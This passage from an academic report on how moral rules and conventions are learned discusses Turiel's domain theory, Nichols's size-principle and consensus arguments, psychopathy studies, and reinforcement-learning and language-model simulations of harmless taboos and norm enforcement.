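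This is still learning from sanctions in Leibo and colleagues' broad sense, which includes any remark that conveys disapproval. May doubts that being told is enough, because parents rarely state the exceptions. A child learns that white lies are often acceptable partly because nobody punishes them, and partly because she does not feel very hurt when told one. The second reason relies on her own experience of harm, which is Turiel's starting point.

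Much of Nichols's theory rests on the size principle. According to this principle, when several hypotheses fit the evidence and one is nested inside another, the narrower one gets more support. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues borrow the principle from research on how people learn words. In May's example, a friend picks a die with between six and ten sides and rolls it twelve times, and every roll is below six. Any of the dice could have produced these rolls, but the six-sided one is the best guess. The chance of any particular sequence is (1/6)¹² with six sides and (1/10)¹² with ten, so the rolls are about 460 times more likely with the six-sided die than with the ten-sided one.

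The same reasoning could separate the two school rules. Suppose a girl divides her time equally between home, school, shops and the playground, and adults correct breaches wherever they see them. She has heard four corrections about pajamas, all at school. If the rule held everywhere, the chance that all four would happen at school would be (1/4)⁴, or 1 in 256, whereas if it held only at school, the chance would be 100%. If she hears even one correction about hitting at home, she can rule out that hitting is wrong only at school. She can therefore learn that the pajama rule is limited to school and the hitting rule is not, without noticing that hitting hurts.

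A child could also learn which rules an authority can suspend. Teachers sometimes let children wear pajamas to school for a day, and nobody complains, but they never set aside a day for hitting. A domain theorist will say that this is because hitting hurts people, and that is surely right. But harm could influence children indirectly, through what adults forbid and permit, without the children themselves making the connection.

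### Agreement as evidence

Nichols also explains why people think some moral claims are true for everyone and others only for some groups. May illustrates this with the seasons. A child in Australia learns that July is in winter and may at first assume this is true everywhere. Then she sees films in which people treat July as summer. She could conclude that they are mistaken, but if enough people say July is in summer, a better explanation is that both sides are right about their own hemisphere. On Nichols's account, people use disagreement about moral claims in the same way, so "stealing is wrong" comes to seem universal and "don't marry your cousin" relative.

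This can be a reasonable inference. Suppose, for illustration, that each person has a 90% chance of recognising a universally true claim, and that people from different places are equally likely to agree or disagree when a claim's truth depends on local standards. A learner asks ten people, each from a different place.

| Result | Chance if the claim is universal | Chance if it is relative | What the result favours |
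|---|---|---|---|
| Nine agree | 0.387 | 0.010 | Universal, by about 40 to 1 |
| Six agree | 0.011 | 0.205 | Relative, by about 18 to 1 |

Earlier researchers had found that people who think a moral claim has wide support also tend to regard it as universally true. This might be because people who are sure that a claim is universal assume that most others accept it. Ayars and Nichols (2020), in *Rational learners and metaethics*, therefore ran several experiments and concluded that people use information about consensus to infer whether a claim is universal. In their last study, participants who rejected universalism thought a range of positions was acceptable but still regarded highly unusual ones as mistaken.

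This gives conventionalists a much better explanation than consolidation alone. English speakers know that other people speak differently, so they regard their vocabulary as local, however ingrained it is. Hitting without provocation, by contrast, seems wrong everywhere because hardly anyone defends it. The explanation also covers harmless taboos, since a person has some reason to think an act wrong everywhere if everyone she knows condemns it, whether or not she believes it hurts anybody.

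However, this inference depends on the quality of the learner's sample. If the ten people all learned the claim from the same teacher and simply repeat it, their agreement is no stronger evidence than one person's word, and favours the universal reading by 0.9 to 0.5, or less than 2 to 1. Similarly, nearly everyone in an isolated village may agree about both hitting and dress. A learner who overlooked their common upbringing would take both rules to be universal, while a careful one would remain unsure about both. Neither learner could use agreement within the village to distinguish the rule about hitting from the rule about dress.

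Preschoolers are in a similar position, because they know little about other countries. Heiphetz and Young (2016) note that on matters without an agreed answer, younger children are more likely than older ones to insist that only one person can be right. If children start out as universalists and give this up only when they meet disagreement, they should at first think that wearing pajamas to school is wrong everywhere, but four-year-olds generally do not. Nichols could answer that they have learned the limits of dress rules from where adults enforce them, as in the example above, but then his theory needs both kinds of evidence to explain children this young.

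Wide agreement on a rule is also weak evidence of whether an authority could change it. Most countries use a red light to mean stop, but people easily accept that governments might have chosen another colour. They accept this because they know that someone had to pick a colour and that others would have worked, not because they have counted how many people agree. A child may likewise know that hitting hurts, and infer from this that a teacher's permission would not make it acceptable.

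Some researchers doubt that people base their views about universality on evidence. Moss and colleagues (2025) point out that these views also shift with social distance and with whether people are cooperating or competing, neither of which has any obvious bearing on whether a claim is universal. Consensus may influence people's views for equally poor reasons. That would weaken Nichols's claim that inferring universality from consensus is rational more than it would weaken conventionalism, which only requires that other people's attitudes influence these views.

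Ayars and Nichols have shown that consensus can change how far people think a claim applies, but not that children's certainty about hitting comes from consensus. People might agree about hitting because each of them can see that it hurts, in which case the consensus would result from the moral judgment. A better test would vary harm and consensus independently, with a new act that hurts but divides opinion and another that is harmless but that everyone condemns.

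### Psychopathy and learning from distress

Psychopathic people might provide a natural experiment. They grow up among much the same rules and punishments as everyone else, but tend to feel little for victims. As adults, they should have trouble telling moral rules from conventions if children need to respond to other people's distress before they can make that distinction, but not if ordinary sanctions are enough to teach it.

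Blair's 1995 study found that psychopathic offenders did not make the moral–conventional distinction, which seemed to support the view that making it requires empathy. Blair proposed that most people have a mechanism that checks their violence when they see signs of distress, and that psychopaths lack it and so never develop a moral domain. Sackris, in *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, counts more than 1,800 citations of the study and notes that philosophers have used the supposed moral incapacity of psychopaths to argue both for and against the view that morality depends on reason. He adds that researchers were abandoning Blair's mechanism by the mid-2000s.

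The psychopathic offenders in Blair's study tended to say that conventional offences, like moral ones, would be wrong whatever the authorities said. This was unexpected, because someone who does not care about victims might be more likely to treat hitting as merely against the rules. Blair suspected that the offenders wanted to appear reformed. If so, their answers are weak evidence of what they understood.

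Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl designed their 2012 study to avoid this by using a forced-choice task, so an offender could not make a good impression by condemning everything. Offenders' overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did on the task, but their IQ and some of the traits that make up those scores did.

This suggests that people can learn to sort offences correctly without much feeling for victims, as a theory of learning from sanctions would predict. But an offender may know which acts other people consider moral offences without seeing them that way himself, much as an atheist can tell which acts a church regards as sins. Psychopathic people also learn less from punishment than others in some experiments, so if they had failed the task, we could not have told whether they lacked empathy or had not learned from sanctions.

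Violence also does not show that someone cannot make moral judgments. Jambon and Smetana (2017) observe that many young children harm others even though they show moral knowledge early. Heiphetz and Young (2013) conclude in a review that signs of distress can prompt moral judgments but are not necessary for them. For example, an adult may condemn a theft that the owner never discovers. This fits Blair's idea of a reflex less well than it fits Turiel's view that children reason about harm.

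### Shared brain regions

Leibo and colleagues cite a 2017 brain-imaging study by Stuart White and colleagues, including Blair, Smetana and Nucci, as evidence that the same brain regions handle moral and conventional norms. The researchers scanned 23 healthy adults who were rating how wrong harmful acts and breaches of convention were, and compared their brain activity with their response to neutral stories. Both kinds of offence activated regions involved in decisions with an emotional element, including parts of the medial frontal cortex and the anterior insula.

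However, harmful acts produced more activity in the anterior cingulate and inferior frontal cortex, while breaches of convention produced more in several temporal regions and at the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes. White and colleagues suggested that harmful acts provoke more emotion, and that judging a breach of convention depends more on working out what the person intended. They concluded that the brain distinguishes the two kinds of offence to some extent, so the study only partly supports Leibo and colleagues' view.

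Even complete overlap would not show how people acquire the rules. The same region can take part in judging whether a meal is worth its price and whether a punch was wrong, since both are evaluations. Each point in a brain scan also covers many neurons, which may be doing different things. And because the participants were adults, the scans cannot show whether they first came to judge an act wrong because they saw a child get hurt or because a parent scolded them.

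Children also seem to use some of the same reasoning about moral and conventional norms. People are more likely to say that someone brought about a side effect on purpose if the effect was bad. *The Side-Effect Effect in Children Is Robust* describes a test of whether this happens only in moral cases. In its stories, someone lets one animal out of a cage knowing that another will get out too. In the moral versions, the second animal's escape pleases or frightens somebody. In the conventional versions, it follows or breaks an arbitrary rule about where such animals may go. The effect appeared in the conventional stories as well as the moral ones. Children could still have separate grounds for thinking each kind of act wrong.

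### Generalising from similar acts

Conventionalists can explain most of the evidence from unfamiliar harms by saying that children generalise from similar acts. The girl in the earlier example might do this when she condemns a new toy that stings. Any theory has to include some generalisation of this kind. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2017) argue that children cannot learn case by case how to weigh different people's interests against each other.

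It is less obvious that they would generalise to the right rule. By the size principle, a child whose parents only ever corrected hitting should infer a rule against hitting rather than a rule against hurting. Nichols also thinks people learn to assume that whatever nobody has forbidden is allowed, which would make the stinging toy acceptable. To condemn it, the girl needs a rule about hurting in general. She could infer one from varied corrections, or someone could tell her. Nucci and Turiel observed that adults often explain moral offences by pointing to what happened to the victim, so children have plenty of chances to hear that hurting is what matters.

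Sanctions could also distinguish harm from other violations in subtler ways. *Mothers' Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions* proposes that infants may learn that the ban on harm is especially important from how firmly their mothers uphold it. A mother may be firm, holding the child back and refusing to give way, or she may be more lenient, distracting him and settling for a compromise. The preschool teachers Nucci and Turiel observed were equally stern about harm and breaches of convention, but children could already have learned the difference at home.

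One way to avoid the problem is to study babies who have had few such lessons. Infants' harmful behaviour increases in the first half of their second year, so most eight-month-olds have rarely been corrected for it. Nobes and colleagues cite a 2013 report by J. Kiley Hamlin that infants of this age prefer toy characters with good intentions over those whose actions have good outcomes. But infants' reaching for a toy does not show that they judge an act to be wrong. And when the ManyBabies consortium later repeated a related experiment in many laboratories, infants showed no preference for a helpful character over an obstructive one.

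Another approach is to weigh the sanctions on an act against those on similar acts. Suppose every reaction a child has seen counts toward a new act in proportion to how similar the acts are, with disapproval adding to its wrongness and approval subtracting. If she has seen fifty reproofs for hitting and biting, and the stinging toy is 0.6 similar to these acts, it starts with a score of 50 × 0.6 = 30, so she condemns it although nobody has ever reacted to it. If she then sees adults openly approve of the toy forty times, its score falls by 40 to −10, and it should seem acceptable. Domain theorists would expect her to go on condemning it as long as she sees that it hurts people for no good reason.

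A decisive experiment would therefore need many adults, in different places and over a long time, to approve of a harmful act, such as using a toy that stings, and to disapprove just as consistently of using a toy that looks the same but tickles. Interviewers would ask children Turiel's questions about both toys and check which toy they thought was harmful. If the children condemned only the stinging toy, generalisation from similar acts could not explain their judgement, because the most direct evidence from sanctions would have supported the opposite judgement. If they condemned only the tickling toy, and knew that it was harmless, sanctions would be enough to produce the moral pattern.

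Researchers could study harms that some communities already approve of, such as caning pupils, since no ethics committee would let them spend months teaching children to approve of hurting people. They could interview children too young to have met much criticism of caning. They would have to ask whether the children thought it was deserved or good for the pupil, because a child who believed either could accept caning without ignoring the harm. The most informative children would be those who believed neither and had never heard an adult object to it.

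## What experiments with learning agents show about harmless taboos

Researchers can't ethically teach children to approve of cruelty, but they can control exactly what a simulated agent experiences. The agent starts with no upbringing, and a programmer can make any act punishable, including a harmless one. Several groups have used such agents to study silly rules, also called spurious norms, which are enforced even though their content brings no direct benefit. If agents learn to enforce these rules in the same way as useful ones, conventionalists might take this as evidence that moral rules are not a special kind of rule.

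### Pointless rules as a source of information

Awá men in Brazil spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, use them as an example of people who follow rules with no obvious practical purpose. The men use only dark feathers and keep their arrows warm in smoke. On nine foraging trips in one season they carried 402 arrows but used nine, and shot most of their game with a shotgun. These are rules and not just habits, because the other villagers mock the one man who uses bright feathers and makes much longer arrows.

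Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a rule important if following it directly benefits someone else, as with a speed limit, and silly if it doesn't. They suggest that groups may gain from silly rules because members can see from the response to violations how many people are willing to punish. Someone who wants to know whether bystanders would help if she were cheated can learn something by watching how they react when a person breaks a silly rule, such as one about which feathers to use.

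Their simulated groups each have 100 members. Some members always punish violations and the rest never do. In each round, the program pairs members at random, makes one the potential victim and the other the bystander, and picks a rule. An outsider then obeys the rule only if the bystander is a punisher. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the outsider obeys and loses 1 when he does not. If it is silly, the victim's payoff is 0 either way. Punishers lose a small amount of payoff each round for signaling that they would punish. Any member can leave the group for good and receive 0 from then on.

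If a share *θ* of the members are punishers, a victim's average payoff under an important rule is

*θ* × 1 + (1 − *θ*) × (−1) = 2*θ* − 1.

Ignoring the payoff lost by signalling, membership is therefore worthwhile only if more than half the members punish. The agents do not know this share, *θ*, so they estimate it as *α*/(*α* + *β*). Each agent starts with values of *α* and *β* that represent its initial belief, then adds one to *α* for each punisher it meets and one to *β* for each non-punisher.

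An agent that starts with 30 and 20 estimates *θ* at 0.6, and meeting one non-punisher lowers this only to 30/51, or about 0.59. An agent that starts with 1.2 and 0.8 also estimates 0.6 but is much less certain, so meeting one non-punisher lowers its estimate to 1.2/3, or 0.4. It may then leave a group in which it would have done well.

Silly rules make this kind of mistake less likely. If nine rules in ten are silly, an agent sees about ten bystanders for every important interaction. If six of the first ten are punishers, the uncertain agent's numbers rise to 7.2 for punishers and 4.8 for non-punishers. Its estimate is still 0.6, but another non-punisher now lowers it only to 7.2/13, or about 0.55. The silly interactions are added to the important ones, so the only loss from getting the extra information is what the agent gives up to signal.

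The researchers ran 1,000 groups at each setting. When agents began with confident and correct beliefs, silly rules brought no benefit, and if signalling greatly reduced agents' payoffs, groups with many silly rules shrank and collapsed more often. The researchers then made the agents uncertain but kept 60% of them as punishers. When nine in ten rules were silly and signalling reduced payoffs only slightly, about 75% of groups survived for 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. Where silly rules were rarer, the surviving groups lost most of their members. When only 40% of agents were punishers, groups with many silly rules collapsed sooner. The researchers count this earlier collapse as a benefit too, because members of a group with so few punishers do better to leave.

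None of these agents learns rules or how to punish. They know from the start what every rule requires and which rules are silly. The simulation also relies on a difference between rules that protect somebody and rules that do not, since information about punishers would be useless to a group with only silly rules. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that important rules probably vary between societies only when something causes them to, whereas silly rules can vary for any reason or none. Much of this is compatible with Turiel's distinction between moral and conventional rules.

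### The berry world

Four years later, a team that included Leibo and two of the same researchers used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and gradually comes to favour those that bring more reward (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*). Each agent had its own small neural network, which began with random settings and no concept of a norm or a punishment.

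The agents move around a grid of 33 by 12 squares, where berries of 24 colours grow. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps and includes eight agents from a population of twelve, each of which sees only the area near it. Eating a berry earns 4 points. Pink berries are poisonous, and an agent that eats one earns only 1 point per berry, starting 100 steps later. Food is plentiful, so the agents hardly compete for it.

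An agent has difficulty learning which berry is poisonous because it has eaten many others by the time the poison takes effect. This is a credit assignment problem, in which the agent has to work out which of its earlier actions led to a result. The learning method also reduces the weight of future rewards by 1% per step, so a loss 100 steps away counts for only about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) of its value.

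Agents can also fire a beam at one another. An agent that eats a taboo berry becomes marked, so the other agents see it in a different colour, but it cannot see this change itself. The payoffs from a hit depend on whether the target is marked.

| Target | Agent that fires | Agent it hits | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unmarked** | −20 | −35 | −55 |
| **Marked** | +15 | −35 | −20 |

Firing always costs 20 points, but hitting a marked agent also earns 35, which leaves a profit of 15. The hit removes the mark.

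Köster and colleagues compared three conditions. In one, no berry was taboo. In the important rule condition, only the poisonous berry was taboo. In the silly rule condition, the poisonous berry and one harmless berry were both taboo. They trained 15 separate populations in each of the two conditions with taboos.

In terms of the punishment inequality from the beginning of this report, *s* is 35, and *c*, the value of the berry an agent passes up, is at most 4. An agent therefore does better to obey a taboo once it can expect more than 4/35, or about 0.11, hits per violation. The agents have to learn from experience that eating certain berries tends to bring a hit, because they do not make this calculation.

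### What the agents learned

The agents learned to avoid the poison only in groups with a taboo, where they soon spent much less time poisoned. The taboo helped because a hit from the punishment beam follows the mistake much sooner than the poison's effects do. After this early learning, the groups with taboos also earned more in total, even counting what they lost through punishment.

The harmless taboo raised the total further, but only for part of the training. Köster and colleagues divided the training, about a billion steps, into ten equal periods. Populations with the extra taboo earned significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods, with *t* values of 3.94, 3.26 and 2.43. With 15 populations in each condition, these correspond to large differences of about 1.4, 1.2 and 0.9 standard deviations. The difference in the sixth period is not significant after correcting for ten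 comparisons, and there was no reliable advantage in the final four periods.

The order in which the populations learned explains why the extra taboo helped. They first stopped firing at unmarked agents, since those shots only lost them points. Then they became better at hitting marked agents, and punishment increased. After that they began to avoid the taboo berries, and punishment declined because there were fewer offenders. They had to learn to enforce the taboos before they could learn to obey them, since an agent learns little from a penalty it rarely receives.

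A second taboo gives agents more chances to practise enforcement. If untrained agents eat 480 berries at random from 24 equally common kinds, they will eat about 20 of each kind, so one taboo produces about 20 violations and two produce about 40. Each violation creates a target worth 15 points. With more of these targets, the agents learn sooner to chase and hit them.

This practice helps to enforce both taboos, because every offender carries the same mark. Learning to obey one taboo doesn't help an agent obey the other in the same way, because it has to learn to recognise each forbidden berry. The harmless taboo protects agents from the poison only indirectly, by making punishment for eating it faster and more certain. Later in training, agents with two taboos ate fewer taboo berries in total than agents with one, although there were twice as many to avoid.

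Differences between populations fit this explanation. Populations that punished more in the first fifth of training generally spent less time poisoned in the second fifth. The correlation was −0.79 with one taboo and −0.39 with two, though the weaker correlation could easily be due to chance. Because agents in a population constantly react to each other, Köster and colleagues also tested them individually. They placed copies of each agent from different stages of training in an otherwise empty room with a single object, and measured how long each copy took to eat a berry or fire at a marked player, up to 30 steps. Agents trained with the harmless taboo were quicker to fire at the marked player and less inclined to approach the poisonous berry.

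The experiment shows that a harmless taboo can bring a net benefit, but it doesn't show that the taboo helps because it is pointless. If it helps by giving agents practice at enforcing rules, a taboo on a second poisonous berry should help at least as much, but Köster and colleagues did not include that comparison. A society that already has plenty of useful rules to enforce might gain little practice from a dress code.

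It is also unclear whether human groups need harmless taboos for practice at enforcement. In the berry world, all the agents start out equally incompetent, and the harmless taboo helps most before they have mastered enforcement. Children, by contrast, grow up among adults who already know how to scold. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes also thinks children learn in the opposite order, with early enforcement building on early compliance. On her account, they get used to approved behaviour, feel uncomfortable when someone departs from it, and so become less friendly to that person. If she is right, children's progress in learning to obey may not depend on first learning to punish.

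People may also transfer enforcement from one rule to another less easily than the agents do. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* proposes testing whether people who watch others punish some violations learn general rules of enforcement and apply them to new violations.

### What the programmers supplied

The agents learned to find food, recognise a mark, aim the beam and avoid certain berries. The researchers decided which berries were taboo, arranged for violations to leave a mark and made punishing offenders profitable. If a hit on a marked agent earned 15 points instead of 35, the punisher would lose 5 points overall, and the agents would have no incentive to enforce the taboo.

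Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown how rules arise or why punishment would evolve, but they suggest several possible sources for the reward for punishing. People might have a slight tendency to punish whatever others punish, and those who fail to do so might be punished too. Or people may first have helped victims retaliate against someone who had hurt them, and received something from the victims in return. If third-party punishment began this way, concern about harm came first and people later extended punishment to harmless acts.

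Vinitsky and colleagues (2023) went further and had agents learn what is punishable. Their agents can observe every sanction in the group, and each trains a classifier, a program that sorts behaviour into approved and disapproved. This is closer to Leibo and colleagues' definition of a norm, because the content of the rules comes from the pattern of sanctions. But the agents still have a built-in motive to punish in line with the group, so the experiment does not explain why anyone would want to punish that way.

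In *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning* (Yaman, Leibo and colleagues, 2022), the rules themselves evolve. Agents choose roles and automatically apply a table that sets how much agents in each role reward or punish agents in every other role. For example, the table might require farmers to reward hunters. Yaman and colleagues note that such sanctions can steer learning "in any direction", in line with Boyd and Richerson's result.

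Their simulation does not treat all tables equally, however. It makes random changes to the current table and keeps those that increase

fitness = *R* − *λk*,

where *R* is the group's average payoff, *k* is the number of rules in the table and *λ* is a penalty for complexity. With illustrative values of *R* = 10, *k* = 3 and *λ* = 0.1, fitness is 9.7. A fourth rule that leaves *R* unchanged lowers it to 9.6, so the group rejects the rule. The tables that evolved rewarded agents for taking roles that the group needed but that otherwise paid badly.

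In this simulation, a group could enforce almost any rule, but it tends to lose rules that don't benefit it. A harmless taboo could survive only if it raised *R* indirectly, as the one in the berry world did for a time. This resembles the earlier argument about group survival, in which harm affects which rules last even though nobody obeys them for that reason. But Yaman and colleagues built in the selection for group payoff, so their results cannot show how strong such selection is among people.

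### Norms without punishment

Agents may be able to learn norms without punishment. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) built agents that assume everyone else may be following a shared set of rules, and try to infer those rules from what the others do. They learn largely from seeing other agents act against their own interests. For example, an agent that walks past ripe apples on a neighbour's land may be following a rule against taking them.

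Suppose a newcomer initially assigns this rule a 5% probability. It expects another agent to walk past the apples 90% of the time if the rule exists and 30% of the time if it doesn't. Each time it sees an agent walk past, the odds in favour of the rule triple. After four observations, the odds have risen from 1:19 to 81:19, a probability of 81%. These figures are illustrative, but Oldenburg and Tan's agents update their beliefs in the same general way.

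Agents obey the rules they come to believe in because their programming reduces their reward for each violation, in proportion to their confidence that the rule exists. Nobody needs to punish them. Oldenburg and Tan tested these agents in a world where apples grow back more slowly if the agents pick too many or let the river become polluted. The agents quickly learned rules about property, cleaning the river and paying the cleaners, and these rules persisted as novices replaced experienced agents. Oldenburg and Tan report that this method needs orders of magnitude less experience than learning norms from sanctions by trial and error.

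By Leibo and colleagues' definition, these rules would be conventions, not norms, because no pattern of sanctioning supports them. Yet they serve some of the same functions as norms. This is a problem for any view that people can learn what is appropriate only from approval and disapproval, though Leibo and colleagues can describe other people's behaviour as precedent.

It does not help Turiel much either, because the agents' commitment to a rule depends on what other agents do, and children interviewed about hitting do not treat the rule against it this way. Suppose the newcomer then sees two agents take the apples. It expects each agent to do so 10% of the time if there is a rule and 70% of the time otherwise, so its confidence in the rule falls from 81% to about 8%. The penalty it attaches to taking the apples falls in proportion.

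Ashery and colleagues (2025) studied an even simpler case, conventions among language models. Pairs of models repeatedly had to choose the same name from a list, and the population came to share a name without central direction. This is close to Lewis's example of drivers choosing a side of the road. The experiment shows that language models can form conventions, but no model had to enforce the name on others or decide whether using a different one would be wrong.

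### Language models that join a group

The berry agents could not use language and had no knowledge of human culture. Later experiments with language models are closer to Leibo and colleagues' picture of the mind, in which people have already absorbed a culture. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) adds a language model to a pair that answer difficult exam questions and then exchange their reasoning. The established pair follow a hidden rule and ignore any newcomer that breaks it. A newcomer that learns the rule sees their reasoning and gives more accurate answers.

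The researchers used 48 arbitrary rules that the models were unlikely to have met in training. One rule was to write more than 400 words, and another was to replace "because" with the invented word "brimble". When the newcomer broke a rule, the others replied only "No response" without explaining what it had done wrong, much as people often express disapproval through silence.

Newcomers that had only a record of the last ten debates largely failed to learn the rules, even with a frontier model. They did better with an extra component that edited their messages to match the group's norms. Some versions of this component copied the style of accepted messages, while others first tried to state the rule or compared accepted messages with rejected ones. Results still varied widely across rules and models.

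Wynn and colleagues then gave the established models some habits unrelated to the enforced rule. In one case, the rule required a particular symbol, but the models also used triangles and the words "side" and "velmish". The newcomer's description of the norm included all four. Newcomers that followed the enforced rule more often also copied more of the irrelevant habits, even when copying put them at a disadvantage. Children copy unnecessary actions too, but according to Wynn and colleagues, children do so because they take the actions to be norms, and they copy less when there is another explanation or a disadvantage to copying.

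In Leibo and colleagues' terms, the newcomers learned conventions along with the norm and could not tell the two apart. This is awkward for a theory in which people learn norms by completing patterns, since recognising a norm means noticing which patterns others enforce. Versions of the component that took account of refusals copied fewer irrelevant habits but still copied some. However, the newcomer was a small model, and a person would probably have more evidence than one-line refusals. Every rule in the experiment was also arbitrary, so the results cannot show whether a language model would respond differently to a rule against hurting someone.

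### From harmless taboos to moral rules

Köster and colleagues use the berry world to explain why societies have so many pointless rules. Leibo and colleagues cite it when they observe that some norms have no material consequence. A conventionalist could try to draw a stronger conclusion from it:

1. Agents learn to obey and enforce a harmless taboo in the same way as a useful one.
2. They do this without a separate mechanism for rules that prevent harm.
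3. People learn norms in much the same way as these agents.
4. If people learn and enforce all norms in the same way, moral rules do not differ in kind from conventions.

Therefore, moral rules do not differ in kind from conventions.

The agents learn both taboos in the same way, but the experiment's design makes this almost inevitable. Eating either berry produces the same mark, and hitting the offender brings the same reward. No agent can see that another has been poisoned, and the experiment without taboos shows that agents cannot learn to avoid the poison even from their own experience. A mechanism that responds to harm would be useless to agents that cannot see harm, so the fact that they learn the taboos without one is not evidence that children lack such a mechanism.

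The poison harms only the agent that eats it, so the taboo against eating it resembles a seat-belt law. Domain theorists would place the reason for it in the prudential domain, not the moral one. The two taboos being compared are therefore a prudential rule and a pointless one, and neither is a moral rule in Turiel's sense.

A conventionalist could answer that the berry could easily be changed to poison the eater's nearest neighbour instead of the eater. Without a taboo, even an agent that understood the poison perfectly would then eat the berry, because it would gain 4 points and lose nothing. With a taboo, agents should learn to avoid it for the same reason as before, and a harmless taboo should again give them useful practice in punishing. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulation, the important rules already protect others, and silly rules were still useful.

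This is a good reply about enforcement. The mechanism Köster and colleagues discovered does not seem to depend on who gets poisoned. But an agent that spares its neighbour only to avoid the beam resembles young children as Kohlberg described them, and Turiel's interviews contradict that description.

The experiment also has no direct equivalent of Turiel's question about whether an act would be wrong without a rule. The tests in the empty room come closest, because no other agent was there to punish a violation. Agents trained with both taboos still avoided the harmless taboo berry as well as the poisonous one. A conventionalist could see this as consolidation, since the agents kept following a rule after the sanctions that taught it were gone.

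But the agents had never been anywhere that punishment was impossible, and they could not learn during the test. They may have avoided the berries only because they could not tell that the situation had changed. Even if their behaviour does answer Turiel's question, it differs from children's answers, because the agents treated the harmless berry and the poisonous one as equally off limits. They reproduce people's ability to follow pointless rules but not the distinction that Turiel set out to explain.

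A better test would let some agents move between places with and without enforcement, and make the effects of poisoning on a neighbour visible. If the agents learned to eat the harmless berry wherever nobody punished it but still avoided the berry that hurt others, they would reproduce the basic pattern of children's answers. Researchers could then check whether this required a built-in dislike of seeing others suffer, because agents rewarded only for their own points would have reason to eat both berries once the punishment stopped.

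The last premise is doubtful too, because people could learn every norm in the same way and still have different reasons for obeying them. A child may learn arithmetic and the names of capital cities from the same teacher, who corrects mistakes in both the same way. The child can still understand that a government could move its capital but could not make two and two equal five. The conventionalist needs to show that how people learn a rule determines how they understand it, and none of these simulations includes anything that corresponds to understanding a reason.

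The experiments strengthen a more modest case for conventionalism. Boyd and Richerson had shown that punishment could keep a pointless rule in place. Köster and colleagues add that agents can learn to enforce such a rule from scratch, and that the rule can make their group better off for a while. If a society punishes people for wearing the wrong feathers, we need not assume that its members think the feathers cause a hidden harm. This weakens the domain theorists' reply that people who condemn apparently harmless acts believe in a hidden harm, though some of those people may well believe in one.

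### Agents that seek reward and people who complete patterns

The berry agents also differ from people as Leibo and colleagues now describe them. The agents start out knowing nothing and learn whatever brings them more points. The 2026 theory assumes that people already have a culture and act by completing learned patterns, with no basic drive to maximise reward. Leibo and colleagues place the 2022 berry experiment among the reward-based theories they want to replace. It would be inconsistent to use the experiment as a model of how people learn norms while rejecting its assumption that learning is driven by reward.

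Proponents of the theory of appropriateness have a reasonable answer. They accept that rewards and punishments influence people, but claim that pattern completion can explain the same effects more simply. Köster and colleagues also suggest that the beam need not represent physical punishment. It could stand for a raised eyebrow that makes someone feel ashamed, so a hit would partly signal what the group disapproves of. On this reading, a harmless taboo would give people more examples of how their society treats offenders, and might strengthen the general pattern of enforcing rules.

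That is a plausible new hypothesis, but the berry experiment did not test it. Its agents learned to enforce because enforcement earned them 15 points, the kind of hand-picked reward that Leibo and colleagues object to. More examples could also confuse a learner that works by completing patterns, as the extra habits confused the newcomers in Wynn and colleagues' experiment.

*A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* distinguishes people who follow a norm for instrumental reasons, such as fear of punishment, from those who sincerely endorse it and find compliance rewarding in itself. The berry agents obey only for instrumental reasons, while Oldenburg and Tan gave their agents a motive to comply for its own sake. Neither experiment shows how a learner could move from the first kind of motive to the second. Consolidation would have to produce that change to explain why hitting seems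 wrong even to a child who expects no punishment.

To support the 2026 theory, researchers would need to repeat the berry experiment with language-model agents that receive no points for punishing. Some groups would have only a useful taboo, while others would also have a harmless one, and the researchers would test whether the extra taboo still made enforcement more reliable. They could also ask the agents Turiel's questions. But language models are trained on many human statements that hurting people is wrong and that dress codes are a matter of custom, so their answers might repeat the distinction that the experiment was supposed to explain.

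## Can a prevailing norm be wrong, and which norms should AI systems follow?

Punishment can sustain cruel rules as well as pointless ones. Leibo and colleagues accept this, and give slavery as an example of a social order that people once considered appropriate and now find abhorrent. In one of their milder examples, people ask women more often than men to do necessary work that brings little reward, and women agree more often. In another, people may never find out how many others dislike their authoritarian government, because it is impolite to talk about politics.

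They therefore deny that "appropriate" corresponds neatly to "morally good" by any neutral standard, which they call a "view from nowhere." This leaves open whether someone can be right to condemn a norm that nearly everyone else accepts.

### The reformer objection

The difficulty comes from what Leibo and colleagues say about moral language. In their account, a person who announces that something is moral asserts that the community approves of it and disapproves of the opposite. Imagine an early abolitionist in a town where nearly everyone approves of slavery. The objection runs as follows:

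1. "Slavery is wrong" asserts that the community disapproves of slavery.
2. The abolitionist's community approves of slavery.
3. So when she says that slavery is wrong, she says something false.

Suppose "slavery is wrong" meant only that the town disapproves of slavery. In a town that approves of it, a woman who says slavery is wrong would be saying something false, and her neighbour who says it is fine would be saying something true, which a poll could confirm. If opinion later changed, her sentence would become true and his false, although slavery would do the same things to people as before. The two would also have nothing to disagree about as long as both knew how the town felt, yet they plainly do disagree.

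The abolitionist's claim about approval may be true if she counts enslaved people as part of the community, since they do not approve of slavery. But the slaveholding town's norms exclude them from the people whose approval counts, and Leibo and colleagues hold that membership of a political community depends partly on who does the recognising. She therefore needs a reason to count enslaved people that does not come from the town's own norms. She would also be unlikely to take back what she said if they turned out to be too few to change the result of the poll.

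The theory could also treat a reformer's words as a sanction instead of a report. Leibo and colleagues say that the function of moral talk is to sanction, which describes reformers much better. People learn what to condemn partly from hearing others condemn it, so each objection makes the next a little more likely. Leibo and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues in which a whole group adopted a minority's convention once the minority reached about 25%. A convention in an experiment is much easier to give up than a practice that powerful people profit from, but reformers may depend on a similar tipping point.

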